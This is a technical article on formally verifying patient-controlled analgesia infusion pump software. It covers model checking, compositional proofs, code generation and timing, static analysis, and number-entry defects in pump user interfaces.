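The checker covered about a fifth of the list, and even a perfectly detailed model would raise that only to 43 of 97. But this count gives a rule about a date stamp the same weight as one about a bolus during the self-test, and the proved rules include several of those that matter most in an infusion.

All 20 properties held, but only after the team changed the model. The FDA's version had timeout transitions without times. Some states that wait for the user, such as the one for entering a dose rate, had no timeout, although the requirements call for an alert if the user leaves the programming unfinished. The team added the missing timeouts and alarm states. Kim and colleagues do not treat this as proof of an error in the FDA's model, because a separate user interface component could issue the alert. The checking exposed a requirement that nobody had assigned to a part of the design.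 The team also had to replace each t with a specific number, so a proof for one value does not automatically cover another.

The University of Pennsylvania's page *Generic PCA Infusion Pump Reference Implementation* describes this modelling as the first of three phases, followed by code generation and deployment on pump hardware.

### What the formulas leave out

A formula can differ in meaning from the English requirement it represents, and the published examples contain several such cases. One of the FDA's requirements reads "No normal bolus doses should be administered when the pump is alarming". The formula that Kim and colleagues give for it rules out bolus requests only during the alarm for an unknown drug. That alarm is part of the drug check, which finishes before the infusion starts, and bolus requests are part of the infusion, so the formula should hold simply because the machines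 run in sequence. It does not cover alarms for a blocked tube or an empty reservoir.

The model may still satisfy the full requirement. Some infusion alarms, including the one for an empty reservoir, are states in the same machine as the bolus request, and the machine can be in only one state at a time. But no published formula tests this argument, and it depends on the model's layout. It would fail if the alarms were in a separate component, as they are in the 2007 model.

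In the 2007 paper, the English property for a blocked tube is that the alarm is active and the pump has stopped. The formula covers only the alarm:

always: if P_out > L_out, then the blockage alarm is active

P_out is the pressure on the patient's side and L_out is its limit. A model whose motor keeps pushing against the blockage while the alarm sounds would satisfy the formula, even though a surge could follow when the tube clears. The formula for air in the line does require a pump speed of zero. Arney and colleagues' controller stops the motor on any alarm signal, so their model may well behave correctly. But checking the blockage formula would not reveal a later change that broke this behavior.

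The gap is different for the self-test. The FDA requires the test to take no longer than t seconds, but the FDA's model represents the whole test as a single state with no duration. Kim and colleagues therefore proved that the pump goes into an alarm state if the test lasts longer than t seconds. A pump whose self-test always took too long would satisfy the formula by raising an alarm every time it was switched on. That may be the safer behaviour, but the pump would still violate the FDA's requirement.

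The requirement for an empty reservoir refers to the volume that the pump calculates. The Alarm Detecting Component does that calculation and was outside the study, so the team replaced the volume with a Boolean variable and proved that the alarm follows whenever the variable is set. The proof does not show that the real software sets the variable in time.

People also make mistakes when they write the mathematics next to the English. In the University of Minnesota's *Infusion Pump Requirements* (2012), one sentence limits the volume of drug the patient receives, but the inequalities under it compare the patient's flow rate with the volume limits. Flow rate is measured in millilitres per hour and volume in millilitres, so an engineer who copied the inequalities into a model would check the wrong quantity.

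When a formula covers only some of the cases in its requirement, a counterexample still reveals a real fault in the model, because a model that violates the formula also violates the requirement. A successful check rules out violations only in the cases the formula covers, so the engineer needs a separate argument for the rest.

The documents behind a model can also contradict each other, and a model built from only one of them could still pass every check. Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus and Answer Set Programming*, examined Kansas State University's requirements for its open PCA pump. They wrote the requirements as logical rules about which events start and stop which conditions, and used a program that reasons over the rules and returns an explanation with each answer. When they replayed the specification's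 own scenarios, all seven runs of ordinary use matched the requirements, but 12 of the 29 runs of exceptions did not. In one scenario the pump should raise an alarm after 10 seconds of excess flow, while the requirement allows one minute. In several others the scenario stops the infusion, while the requirement only slows it to the low rate that keeps the vein open.

### A dose limit that blocks only boluses

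Vašíček and colleagues also found that that specification could allow an overdose. The pump refuses a bolus that would take the total over the maximum for a set period, but no rule applies the maximum to the basal flow. Arney and colleagues' overdose properties are similar, since they govern only whether the pump delivers a requested bolus.

In this example, a pump has a limit of 7 mg in any hour, a basal rate of 2 mg an hour, boluses of 2 mg and a lockout of 10 minutes. The patient is in severe pain when the pump starts, presses the button three times, and falls asleep. We assume each bolus arrives all at once to keep the arithmetic simple.

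| Minute | Event | Drug delivered in the past hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pump starts, first bolus | 2.0 mg |
| 10 | Second bolus | 4.3 mg |
| 20 | Third bolus | 6.7 mg |
| 30 | Basal flow continues | 7.0 mg |
| 60 | Basal flow continues | 8.0 mg |

The pump's rule allows the third bolus because the total after it is below the 7 mg limit. The basal flow then raises the total to 8 mg just before the first bolus drops out of the one-hour window. The property "the pump never delivers a bolus that would exceed the limit" is true at every moment in the table, but the property that protects the patient, "the amount delivered in the past hour never exceeds the limit", is false from minute 30 onwards.

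The error comes from the time before the pump started. At minute 20, the window still contains 40 minutes with no drug, and as it moves forward, basal flow replaces that empty time. After an hour of continuous running the problem disappears, because each minute of basal flow that enters the window replaces one that leaves. It could return after any long stop. If the patient in the example had pressed a fourth time at minute 30, under Kansas State's rules the pump would have refused the bolus, issued a warning and cut the flow to a very low rate. That would have kept the total close to the limit, so the patient would have received less drug than if they had fallen asleep after the third dose.

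In the published case, the limit left room for two and a half boluses in four hours, and the patient made three requests 40 minutes apart. The pump refused the third request when the requests began four hours after the start, but delivered all three when they began 40 minutes after the start. After the earlier requests, the total later exceeded the limit by up to half a bolus for about 45 minutes. The people who wrote the specification confirmed that they had left out the rule for basal flow by accident. The harm from an excess of this size would depend on the drug and the volume.

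The researchers first found the fault by chance, when they chose times that revealed it, much as a tester might. They then fixed a routine scenario with a single bolus and had the program search for a dose limit and a period that would produce an overdose. It found some in 38 minutes. The method of Vašíček and colleagues complements model checking, which tries every order of events for settings that an engineer has fixed in advance, by fixing the events and searching over the settings. It also treats the drug delivered as a continuous quantity. A clock in a timed automaton cannot do that, because the flow changes between basal and bolus delivery, and the 2007 model counts the drug in whole units instead. However, the method's running time grows exponentially with the number of bolus requests.

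There are two ways to repair the rule. The pump could cut the basal flow when the total reaches the limit, which seems to have been the original intention. In the example, the flow would drop to a trickle at minute 30 and the pump would call a nurse, but the patient would lose pain relief in the meantime. Vašíček and colleagues prefer to have the pump count a full period of basal flow in advance when it decides whether to allow a bolus. With 2 mg set aside, 5 mg remain for boluses, so the pump refuses the third request and the total peaks at 6 mg. The patient gets one dose fewer in the first hour, but pain relief is not interrupted. This repair works only if the basal flow alone stays within the limit. After the change, a 48-minute search found no overdose, but Vašíček and colleagues do not regard this as a proof of safety, because another sequence of events might still cause an overdose.

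The University of Minnesota's requirements partly avoid the gap. They limit the total volume the patient receives across all kinds of delivery, so basal flow counts in the same way as a bolus. The limit applies to the whole prescription, not to each hour.

### Proving the parts separately

Checking a whole pump at once becomes slow because the number of possible combinations multiplies. The alarm component in the University of Minnesota's generic PCA model can raise 18 different alarms, which alone allow 262,144 on-off combinations.

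*Compositional Verification of a Medical Device System* (Murugesan, Whalen and colleagues, 2013) avoided this by giving each component a contract. A contract has an assumption about the component's inputs and a guarantee about its outputs that holds as long as the assumption does. Engineers prove each component's guarantee separately and then, without looking inside the components again, prove that the guarantees together imply the requirement for the whole system.

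In the paper's toy example, component A assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output of less than twice the input. Component B receives A's output, also assumes an input below 20, and guarantees an output of less than its input plus 15. If the system's input is a whole number no greater than 9, A's output is at most 17. That satisfies B's assumption, so B's output is at most 31. If the system's input could reach 15, A's own assumption would still hold, but its output could be as high as 29, so B's guarantee would no longer apply.

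At every moment, the system's guarantee must hold if its assumptions have held from the start until then. Showing this for a system with n components takes n + 1 proofs at this level. For each component, one proof shows that the system's assumptions and the other components' guarantees imply that component's assumption. The last proof shows that the system's assumptions and all the components' guarantees imply the system's guarantee.

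Murugesan and colleagues started from the requirement that if the estimated drug remaining in the reservoir falls below a threshold during an infusion, the software must raise visual and audible alarms and stop the flow. They divided this requirement between two components. The Alarms component guarantees that it raises a critical alarm when the volume is too low during an infusion, and the Infusion Manager guarantees that it stops the flow whenever there is a critical alarm. Each guarantee is easier to prove than the full requirement, and together they ensure that the flow stops when the reservoir runs low during an infusion.

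The team described the connections between components in AADL, the architecture language that Thiagarajan and colleagues used for the open PCA pump, and the behaviour of each component in Simulink and Stateflow. The proof tools used k-induction, which proves a property by showing that it holds for the first k steps, and that whenever it has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. This works even when a model contains numbers of unlimited size.

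| Check | Properties | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms component | 11 | 46.5 seconds |
| Infusion Manager component | 15 | 224.5 seconds |
| Combining the contracts | 19 | 2 seconds |
| Whole model at once | 19 | More than an hour, 12 proved |

The component method took 273 seconds in all. When the team put both components into a single model and ran the same 19 system properties, the tool proved only 12 of them within the one-hour limit. These times exclude the work of choosing the components and writing 26 properties for them, which the single model does not need. At publication, the team had formalised and proved about 30% of the top-level software requirements. The requirements come from Minnesota's own list, so this figure is not comparable with the 20 out of 97 in the 2011 study.

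Trying to write and prove the properties revealed errors at every level. One requirement capped how far the flow could exceed the prescribed rate at any instant. No pump can satisfy it when a bolus begins or ends, because the prescribed rate jumps and the motor needs time to follow. The state machines contained the most errors, mainly at boundaries. For example, some alarms failed to sound at the moment a fault occurred.

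The hardest errors to repair came from how the team had divided the pump into components. They could not prove that no infusion takes place while the reservoir is below its threshold, because the Infusion Manager stops only for a critical alarm, and the Alarms component raises this alarm only during an infusion. If a nurse started a pump with an almost empty reservoir, it would begin to infuse before the alarm stopped it. Both components behaved as their contracts required. The team planned to add a component that reports whether it is safe to infuse.

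The formula for the original reservoir requirement also allows that start. It requires zero commanded flow at the current step if the pump was infusing with too little volume at the previous step, so the model can infuse for one step before it has to stop. The formula omits the alarms, whereas the 2007 blockage formula omits the requirement to stop the flow. The volume is also an estimate, which the software calculates by subtracting the estimated amount delivered from the starting volume. If the motor delivers more than the software commands, the reservoir can run dry before the estimate reaches the threshold, and neither component will react.

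The method also assumes that all components run in step, so it does not suit a pump whose parts run on separate clocks or exchange messages that may arrive late. It can prove that a condition always holds, but not that something eventually happens. Murugesan and colleagues consider this a small loss because most safety rules have a deadline, which can be expressed as an "always" property. The tools calculate with exact fractions, whereas most software uses rounded numbers, so rounding can make a program violate a property that the tools have proved. When the combined proof fails, the counterexample may describe something that the real components never do, because a contract only approximates its component. The team also wrote each component's properties twice, once for each tool, and copied them by hand.

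The University of Minnesota's *Generic Patient Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump Project* offers its requirements, models, proof files and generated C code for public download, so other engineers can repeat the checks. *Linking abstract analysis to concrete design*, a 2014 paper by the Minnesota and Pennsylvania groups, describes a hierarchical method for verifying the safety of medical devices. Murugesan and colleagues' proofs apply to the model from which the C code is generated, so they would not reveal an error in the code generator, the compiler, or the code that connects the software to the pump's sensors and motor.

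## From a checked model to the code in the pump

In their 2011 study, Kim and colleagues turned their checked UPPAAL model of the generic PCA pump into a C program and ran it on a real pump. Lee (2011) describes the hardware in *Toward the model-based development of a GPCA reference implementation*. Used and recalled PCA pumps were available on eBay, and the team removed the manufacturer's microcontroller and connected the motor, switches and buzzer to its own boards.

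According to Lee, the program had three parts. A software tool generated the code that decides which state the pump is in and when it changes state. The team wrote the code that connects this logic to a clock, the buttons and the sensors. The team also wrote the functions that appear only as names in the model, such as those that signal the motor to turn. UPPAAL had checked only the logic in the generated part.

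### What the code generator produces

The tool, TIMES, stores the model's transitions as rows in a table. Each row records the state that the transition leaves, the state it enters, any signal it shares with another state machine, and whether it is active. The program runs through the table repeatedly. When it finds an active row whose guard is true, it changes state, switches off the rows that leave the old state and switches on the rows that leave the new one. For example, while an infusion is paused, the two active rows are one that resumes the infusion and one that raises an alarm if the pause lasts too long.

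If both guards are true on the same pass, the program takes whichever row comes first in the table. Unless the engineer has set a priority, a model checker explores both choices, so it has already examined the behaviour that the table order produces.

Kim and colleagues doubted that a programmer could translate a model of this size into code by hand without significant errors. Generating the code avoids those translation errors, but the result depends on TIMES and the C compiler being correct. In its account of its software research, the FDA expects that engineers can prove that software derived from a verified model conforms to that model. Kim and colleagues argued that their program conforms to its model and then tested the program, but they did not prove that it conforms.

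### Taking the patient out of the program

The pump's program must not include the automaton that simulated the patient during model checking, because it would request boluses itself. But TIMES generates code only for a closed system, one whose inputs all come from within the model, so its output includes the simulated patient. The generated code represents a bolus request as a pair of matching rows, one for the pump and one for the simulated patient, and the program executes both together. The team could not easily remove the simulated patient without breaking the pump's code.

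Instead, they edited the model, replacing each outside signal with a true-or-false variable, so the bolus transition now has the guard "request is true" and the action "set request to false". They then deleted the simulated patient and generated code for the pump alone. Finally, they wrote a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest, to watch the real button. When the patient presses it, the thread sets the variable to true if the pump is infusing normally and otherwise ignores the press.

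Kim and colleagues call this separation of the environment from the model the most error-prone part of development based on generated code. UPPAAL checked a model that included the environment, but the code is generated from an edited model without it. The programmer also has to decide how the code handles inputs that never occur in the checked model. In that model, a bolus request occurs only when the pump is ready to accept it, but a real patient can press the button at any time.

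The published outline of the button thread allows an error because it checks the pump's state and sets the variable in two separate steps. Suppose the thread finds the pump infusing normally, a blocked tube then puts the pump into an alarm state, and the thread then sets the variable to true. Nothing in the alarm state resets the variable, so when the nurse clears the tube and restarts the infusion, the pump delivers a bolus that the patient requested some time ago. Kim and colleagues argue that old requests cannot act again because the program resets the variable in a single indivisible step. That prevents the pump from delivering the same request twice, but it does not prevent this sequence. The full program may lock the two steps together, which would solve the problem. A tester would be unlikely to find the fault, because the alarm has to occur in the instant between the two steps.

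### Testing the pump against the model

Because people had written part of the program, the team ran conformance tests, in which the real pump and the model receive the same inputs and should behave the same way. A tester program on a separate computer sent button presses and hardware faults to the pump over a network. The pump reported its current state to the tester at regular intervals.

Each test must start with the pump in the right state. To test the alarm for a long pause, the tester must first start an infusion and then pause it, which takes a series of steps in the right order. The team found these steps by having UPPAAL check the false claim that the pump never reaches the paused state. UPPAAL returned a counterexample that ends in that state. The tester replayed the counterexample's inputs on the pump, waited longer than the permitted pause, and saw the pump enter the alarm state.

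The paper describes this result as proof that the pump meets the requirement, but the result covers only one route to the paused state and one waiting time. The tester also looked for the alarm state in the software, so the test would not have detected a disconnected buzzer. The team chose and ran its tests by hand. It planned to cover many more sequences with UPPAAL-TRON, a tool that feeds inputs to a running system and compares its responses with a timed model.

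Each manual step also has to be repeated when a requirement changes. *Compositional Verification of a Medical Device System* relied on copying properties by hand between two tools. For the same kind of pump software, *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) compares properties that engineers wrote by hand from component contracts with properties that a tool generated from them. The handwritten properties tended to lag behind changes to the contracts, so the same contract could pass with one set and fail with the other. Checking each set also revealed cases in which the design model itself misbehaved.

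### When the pump is slower than its model

In the UPPAAL model, a signal passes from the patient to the pump instantly. In a real pump, the software has to detect the button press, pass it to the control program, wait for that program's next turn to run, and send a command to the motor. In the doctoral dissertation *Safety-Assured Model-Based Development of Real-Time Embedded Software*, Kim (2015) measured how these delays affect a proved property.

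The pump was required to start a bolus within 500 milliseconds of the patient's request. UPPAAL proved that the model met this requirement, and TIMES generated the code. Kim installed the code on a Baxter PCA pump, pressed the button 60 times and timed the motor with an oscilloscope. The bolus started too late in 53 of the 60 tests. The delays ranged from 456 to 748 milliseconds and averaged 610.

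Kim then added the delays to the model, using new automata for the input side, the output side and the control program's schedule. On this pump, the software checked the button every 50 milliseconds and ran the control program every 100 milliseconds, and a command to the motor could wait up to 300 milliseconds before the output software picked it up. With these delays included, UPPAAL found that the pump could exceed the 500-millisecond limit, but proved that it would stay within 1,430. That figure allows 490 milliseconds for the press to reach the control program, 500 for the program's logic and 440 for the command to reach the motor. The slowest measured response took about half as long, because the proof has to allow for every delay being at its longest at once.

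Some designs have no limit because the software can miss an input. A press in Kim's tests lasted at least 100 milliseconds, so software that checks every 50 milliseconds always detects it. If the software checked every 150 milliseconds, a short press could begin and end between two checks, and the bolus would never start. Kim's method therefore requires engineers to verify that the software detects every input, that neither the input nor the output buffer overflows, and that the control program does not change state on its own before it reads the input.

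A patient waiting for pain relief would hardly notice an extra second, but a similar delay in responding to air in the line could be dangerous. With the tube in the earlier example, a pump running at 1,000 mL an hour must stop within 1.6 seconds, and a delay of 1.43 seconds would use up almost all of that time.

### Changing the code to allow for the delays

Relaxing the requirement is one way to deal with a slow platform, and Kim also tried changing the code. In a second experiment, the bolus had to start between 150 and 470 milliseconds after the request. Kim measured the pump's own delays 20 times each. The pump took between 50 and 151 milliseconds to register a press, and between 100 and 303 to act on a command to start the motor. Together these add 150 to 454 milliseconds, whatever the control program does. To stay within the requirement, the program must therefore respond between 0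 and 16 milliseconds after it reads the press:

- Shortest response: 150 − (50 + 100) = 0 milliseconds
- Longest response: 470 − (151 + 303) = 16 milliseconds

The ordinary code generator would have copied 150 and 470 straight into the program, and the pump's delays would have come on top. A change to one transition also affects the timing of others, so Kim used integer linear programming, a method for finding the best whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities, to adjust all of them together. The results, in milliseconds, come from 20 tests of each interval with each version of the code:

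| Interval | Allowed | Original code | Adjusted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to start of bolus | 150–470 | 603–843 | 155–459 |
| Start to end of bolus | 300–750 | 603–907 | 595–619 |
| Request to end of bolus | 450–1,220 | 1,400–1,710 | 747–1,070 |

The second row matters most for the dose. If the motor runs at a constant speed, the volume delivered is proportional to the time it runs. With the original code, the average bolus lasted 845 milliseconds, about 13% longer than the maximum allowed. This result shows how a timing error can become a dosing error, but it comes from a simplified test model, so it does not show how large an overdose a commercial pump would give.

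If the platform is too slow, the calculation has no solution. This pump came close, since no adjustment could have met the first requirement if its longest delays had totaled 17 milliseconds more. Kim writes that once the calculation finds a solution, the timing needs no further verification or testing. That is true only if the measured delays are the longest that can ever occur. The longest of 20 measurements may not be, and a rare slower response would break the guarantee.

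Kim proposes testing in two stages when a platform's internal delays are unknown, perhaps because the manufacturer keeps its code secret. Engineers first measure the total delay from the button press to the motor. If it is too long, they measure the delay at each step to find which steps are slow.

### Moving the same code to another pump

Kim wanted to reuse the generated logic on pumps from different manufacturers, but the pumps differed in ways that models of the logic do not include. The Baxter PCA II syringe pump has a sensor that detects a nearly empty syringe. Hospira's LifeCare 4100 does not, so its software must work out the remaining volume another way. Both pumps have the same requirement for a low-reservoir alert, but evidence that one meets it does not apply to the other. Manufacturers do not publish how their sensors and motors connect, so Kim identified the function of each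 pin by trying the possible combinations.

To reduce the amount of handwritten connecting code, Kim described each platform in AADL, the architecture language used in the Minnesota and Kansas State projects, and built a library of code templates. A program reads the description, picks the templates and fills in the blanks. The templates also handle differences in units. For example, the period of a task that runs every 500 milliseconds is set to 500 on one operating system, but to 50 on a simpler platform that counts in steps of 10 milliseconds. A programmer who forgot the conversion would make the task run ten times too slowly. Engineers still write the templates by hand, though they only need to write and test each one once, and nobody has proved the templates correct.

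### The Open PCA pump

Kansas State University's Open PCA pump follows the same path from requirements to code, but its designers planned the connections between the stages from the start. Brian Larson wrote the first draft of the requirements document, which follows a US Federal Aviation Administration requirements handbook. Under the handbook's method, engineers outline the system's architecture while they are still writing requirements, so that each requirement belongs to a particular part. *Architecturally Integrated Hazard Analyses for Medical Application Platforms*, a poster about the wider research programme, lists the requirements document of more than 80 pages alongside architecture models, an assurance case and suggested student projects.

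The AADL model divides the pump into four subsystems: operation, safety, power, and the fluid system with its sensors and motor. Each thread in the operation software has a narrow task, such as setting the flow rate, checking bolus requests or tracking the maximum drug per hour. According to Thiagarajan and colleagues, the safety subsystem has its own software and hardware, separate from those used in normal operation. Three physical devices detect faults, log them and show that the infusion has stopped. Software threads in their own protected area of memory look for more complex faults, so a bug that made the operation software overwrite the wrong memory should not damage the fault-detection code. In Baxter's triple-channel Colleague pump, by contrast, a single buffer overflow stopped all three infusions.

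Engineers write the threads' behaviour in the Behavior Language for Embedded Systems with Software (BLESS) and check it by theorem proving instead of model checking. They attach a condition to each state, and the proof must show that every transition makes the next state's condition true. For a thread that checks bolus requests, the condition on the state "ready" might be that the lockout interval has passed since the last bolus began. If a transition leads from "alarm" straight to "ready" without testing the clock, the proof fails at that transition, because an alarm can end one minute after a bolus. The earlier model-checking example revealed the same fault through a counterexample. A theorem prover can also leave the lockout interval as a symbol, so one proof can cover every value, whereas Kim and colleagues had to choose a number before they could run UPPAAL.

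A proof of this kind shows only that a thread meets its specification, so a mistake in the specification carries over into the code. Vašíček and colleagues found such a mistake in this project's dose limit, which blocks only boluses.

The proofs also depend on assumptions about how threads exchange messages and when they run, which is where Kim measured the delays. The AADL standard describes run-time services that handle both, but an earlier mathematical definition of these services left out time. *Formalization of the AADL Run-Time Services with Time* (Larson and Ahmad, 2025) adds it, extends the services to state machines written in BLESS, and gives an example implemented with HAMR, a toolset for building embedded systems from AADL models. With time included, engineers can prove that several threads working together meet a deadline and state what the operating system has to provide. They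 still have to measure whether a particular processor provides it.

### Static analysis of the finished code

Static analysis examines program code without running it. It applies to all the code, including the parts that people wrote by hand, and needs no model. The C fragment below stores alarms in a queue with room for eight. It contains the missing-brackets mistake that seems to appear in the 2007 diagram of the alarm manager:

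```c
int queue[8];
int tail = 0;

void add_alarm(int id) {
    queue[tail] = id;
    tail = tail + 1 % 8;
}
```

The programmer meant `(tail + 1) % 8`, which returns to 0 after 7. Without the brackets, `tail` increases by one each time. The first eight alarms go into positions 0 to 7, so a tester who sets off only eight sees nothing wrong. The ninth alarm goes into position 8, outside the queue, and overwrites whatever the compiler has placed there. If that is the flow rate, the pump now has an alarm's identification number as its rate.

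A static analysis tool can find the fault by working out which values `tail` can take. `tail` starts at 0 and rises by one with every alarm, and nothing stops it at 7, so the tool warns that the program may write outside the queue. With the brackets in place, the remainder after division by 8 is always between 0 and 7 because `tail` starts at 0, so the tool can conclude that every write stays inside the queue.

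A bug-finding tool searches for likely errors and tries to give few false warnings. To finish in a reasonable time, it may follow a chain of calls only so far, and one that stopped after five alarms would miss a fault that needs nine. Code that produces no warnings may therefore still contain an error. A sound tool considers every value that a variable could have, so if it gives no warning about buffer overflows, there are none, provided that the tool works correctly and its assumptions about the hardware hold. It also gives more false warnings than a bug-finding tool. If `tail` came from a hardware counter that can only hold 0 to 7, a sound tool without that information would warn about an overflow that could never happen. SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language, has tools that can prove the absence of errors such as buffer overflows, and *Verifying User Interfaces using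 SPARK Ada* (2025) applies it to the T34 syringe driver.

The FDA's software laboratory began publishing on static analysis of medical devices in 2008. Its papers include one by Jetley, Jones and Anderson on medical device software and CodeSonar, a commercial bug-finding tool, and a 2009 article by Jetley and Chelf on diagnosing defects in devices. In its general account of this research, the agency describes static analysis as very effective at detecting errors such as buffer overflows, which human reviewers easily miss, but gives no figures for how many errors the tools found or how many warnings were false. It also says the tools trace every possible path through a program, which fits sound tools better than bug-finding ones. Manufacturers were adopting commercial tools by then, partly because ordinary desktop computers had become fast enough to run them. The FDA has since asked for static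 analysis in submissions for new pumps.

Neither type of tool has built-in information about what the pump is supposed to do, so both could pass a program that delivers ten times the prescribed dose, as long as the calculation stays within the computer's memory and number limits. The tools can detect that error only if someone writes the dose limit into the code as a condition to check.

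## Checking the user interface

A pump's controller can meet all its safety requirements and still deliver ten times the prescribed dose, because it delivers whatever rate it is given. If a nurse types 100.1 mL an hour and the pump stores 1001, an accurate motor will pump 1,001 mL an hour. The drug library may accept the wrong number, as with the Alaris SE's double key presses. Number entry therefore needs its own analysis, covering both the software that processes key presses and what the user can see on the screen.

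Much of this work comes from CHI+MED (Computer-Human Interaction for Medical Devices), a British research project with members at Queen Mary University of London, Swansea University and University College London. FDA engineers co-wrote several of its papers. In *Safer Interactive Medical Device Design*, Curzon, Blandford and colleagues argue that a device's design should help users avoid mistakes as well as meet its specification. The UK regulator counted more than 1,000 infusion pump incidents between 2005 and 2010, according to *The benefits of formalising design guidelines* (Masci, Rukšėnas and colleagues, 2013). Several of these involved number entry errors, such as setting the wrong rate or failing to confirm it.

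### A decimal point that disappears

Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS*, examined the source code of a commercial pump with a numeric keypad. They do not name the pump, which has left the US market. Until the user enters a decimal point, each digit key multiplies the displayed number by ten and adds the digit. The pump accepts numbers up to 1200. Numbers of 100 or more cannot have a fractional part, so the pump ignores the decimal key once the display shows 100 or more. A user who types 100.1 sees this:

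| Key | Display | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 × 10 + 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 × 10 + 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 × 10 + 0 |
| . | 100 | Ignores the key, with no warning |
| 1 | 1001 | 100 × 10 + 1, which is within the limit |

By the same rules, a user who types 100.0 gets 1000. If the user types 200.1, the software calculates 2001, which is over the limit, and the pump displays "HIGH". Because the pump accepts 200 and 201, the user may conclude that it is broken. The silent tenfold error therefore affects only entries from 100.0 to 120.0, whereas the range in the paper runs to 1200.

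The study found two more defects. The pump accepts 9.9.1 as 9.91, which is about a tenth of the dose if the user meant 99.1. It also stores 10.09 as 10, because it allows only one decimal place for numbers between 10 and 100.

The error comes from combining the rules, each of which makes sense alone. Tenths of a millilitre are of little use at high rates, and ignoring a key that has no valid effect seems harmless. The researchers found similar problems when they tried similar key sequences on another manufacturer's pump.

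### Proving a rule about the decimal key

The researchers translated about 2,000 lines of the pump's C++ code by hand into the language of PVS, a theorem prover. They then wrote a rule that after the user presses the decimal key, the pump must either have registered a decimal point or be in its error mode, which halts entry and shows a warning.

To test the rule, the analyst divides the pump's possible states into groups, which avoids examining every number separately. In the first group, the number is below 100, the user has entered no decimal point and there is no error. For each key, the prover works out which group the pump moves to and checks that the cases cover every possibility. A digit that takes the number to 100 or more leads to a second group, where pressing the decimal key neither registers a point nor puts the pump in its error mode, so the rule fails. This analysis took twenty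 theorems. The path through the groups also shows which keys to press, and the researchers used such sequences to confirm the defects on the real pump.

This rule finds the cause of the 100.1 and 200.1 errors but would not find the causes of the other two. When the user presses the decimal key a second time while entering 9.9.1, the pump has already registered a point, so the rule holds. Catching that defect requires another rule, for example that a second press must trigger the error mode.

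The researchers analysed only part of the software and had neither the design documents nor the library code it used. Working from the source code still had an advantage, because the code differs from the paper's prose description. In the description, the pump shows a warning when a digit exceeds the allowed precision, but the translated code drops the digit silently. A model built from the description would have missed the lost 9 in 10.09.

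### When the display does not determine the next number

Many pumps have arrow keys instead of a keypad, and the effect of an arrow key can depend on something the user cannot see. In their 2013 study, Masci and colleagues turned this concern into a rule called predictability: what the user can see now determines what the next key press will do. In symbols, let I(p) be what the user can see after the key sequence p. The interface is predictable if, for all key sequences p, q and r:

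if I(p) = I(q), then I(pr) = I(qr)

Here pr means the keys in p followed by the keys in r. If two users reach the same display by different key sequences, pressing the same further keys must give them the same result.

The researchers tested the rule on two commercial pumps, the B. Braun Infusomat Space and the Alaris GP. They modeled each pump and an ideal user who understands the pump perfectly but sees only the current display and remembers nothing. The SAL model checker then searched for a state in which the user's prediction differed from the pump's display.

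On the B. Braun pump, the left and right keys move a cursor between digits, and the up and down keys change the digit under the cursor. If a key press would take the number below the minimum, the pump shows 0.1 and stores another number in a hidden memory, which the next up or down key recalls. Moving the cursor clears the memory. The same display can therefore lead to two results:

| Keys pressed from 0 | Display and cursor | Hidden memory | Result of pressing "up" |
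|---|---|---|---|
| Up, left, down | 0.1, cursor on tens | 10 | 10 |
| Up, left, down, left, right | 0.1, cursor on tens | Empty | 10.1 |

The difference here is only 1%, but it can be larger on the Alaris pump. If the display shows 10, one press of the fast-up key gives 11, but if the user has held the key down long enough, the next number is 20. The checker first reported two mismatches that the researchers could remove by giving the ideal user better rules, such as "at 0, the step is 1". They could not remove the third, because at 10 the step depends on how long the user has held the key, and the display does not show that.

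The researchers built these models by reading the manuals and trying the pumps, which they acknowledge can introduce errors. One published listing does not match their result: as printed, the rule for the B. Braun down key would set the display to 0 in the example above, so the hidden memory would never be used. The researchers report that the problem occurs on the real pump, so the mistake is probably in the listing. *Verification of User Interface Software* (Harrison, Masci and colleagues, 2017) treats validating such models as a separate challenge.

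The assumption that the user remembers nothing is practical because nurses are often busy with several tasks, and one who returns to a half-programmed pump has to rely on the screen. But Masci and colleagues go too far in arguing that if the ideal user cannot predict the next number, no real user can. A nurse who is holding down a key knows that she is doing so, and may have learned that the numbers will soon jump. The ideal user also knows every rule of the software, which few nurses do, so a pump can pass the test and still surprise nurses.

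### Defects in pumps on the market

A predictable interface can also be dangerous. On some devices, pressing "down" at the minimum value changes it to the maximum. This rollover satisfies the predictability rule because the result is always the same. But users of one insulin pump accidentally programmed the largest possible bolus this way, and one suffered severe hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar). Masci, Oladimeji and colleagues, in *Using PVSio-web to demonstrate software issues in medical user interfaces*, take this case from a 2014 safety notice by the manufacturer, Medtronic. Rollover is one of about 30 design issues they found in nine commercial devices from six manufacturers.

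Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *A generic user interface architecture for analyzing use hazards*, approached the problem from incident reports. They divided a typical pump interface into parts, such as the software that interprets keys and the software that decides what to display, and asked how each part could contribute to a known kind of mistake. This produced 60 potential design errors in number entry, a more detailed list than the FDA's table of use hazards. Examples from pumps on the market include:

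| What the user does | What the pump does | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Types 0.01 when the minimum is 0.1 | Stores 0.1 without warning | Ten times too high |
| Types 10, pauses for a second, and means to add a 9 | Stores 10 and asks for the volume | About a tenth of the intended 109 |
| Changes 91 to 0.9, then selects another field without confirming | Keeps 91 without warning | About 100 times too high |

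In the second case, the 9 may end up in the volume field. According to Masci and colleagues, entering the right number in the wrong field appears to be the most common kind of use error in pump incident reports. The list shows that these errors can happen but not how often they do, and the researchers do not claim that it is complete. CHI+MED's *Infusion pumps* page reports that regulators and hospitals use the findings to raise awareness of the problems.

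### An interface built from its specification

The same methods can be used before a pump exists. The FDA's model of a generic PCA pump came with a simple interface for developers that did not reflect how nurses would use it. In *Model-Based Development of the Generic PCA Infusion Pump User Interface Prototype*, Masci, Ayoub and colleagues (2013) wrote a PVS specification for a new interface with arrow keys and a range of 0 to 99,999. PVS turned the specification into a running program, which they connected to a picture of the pump on a tablet.

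The researchers chose five of the FDA's 97 requirements for number entry. These cover whether the user can set the flow rate, what ranges the pump supports, and the step size for changing the volume. They wrote the requirements as rules for an abstract pump and matched each term in the rules to a part of their interface. PVS then generated the statements to prove. The worked example took less than a second.

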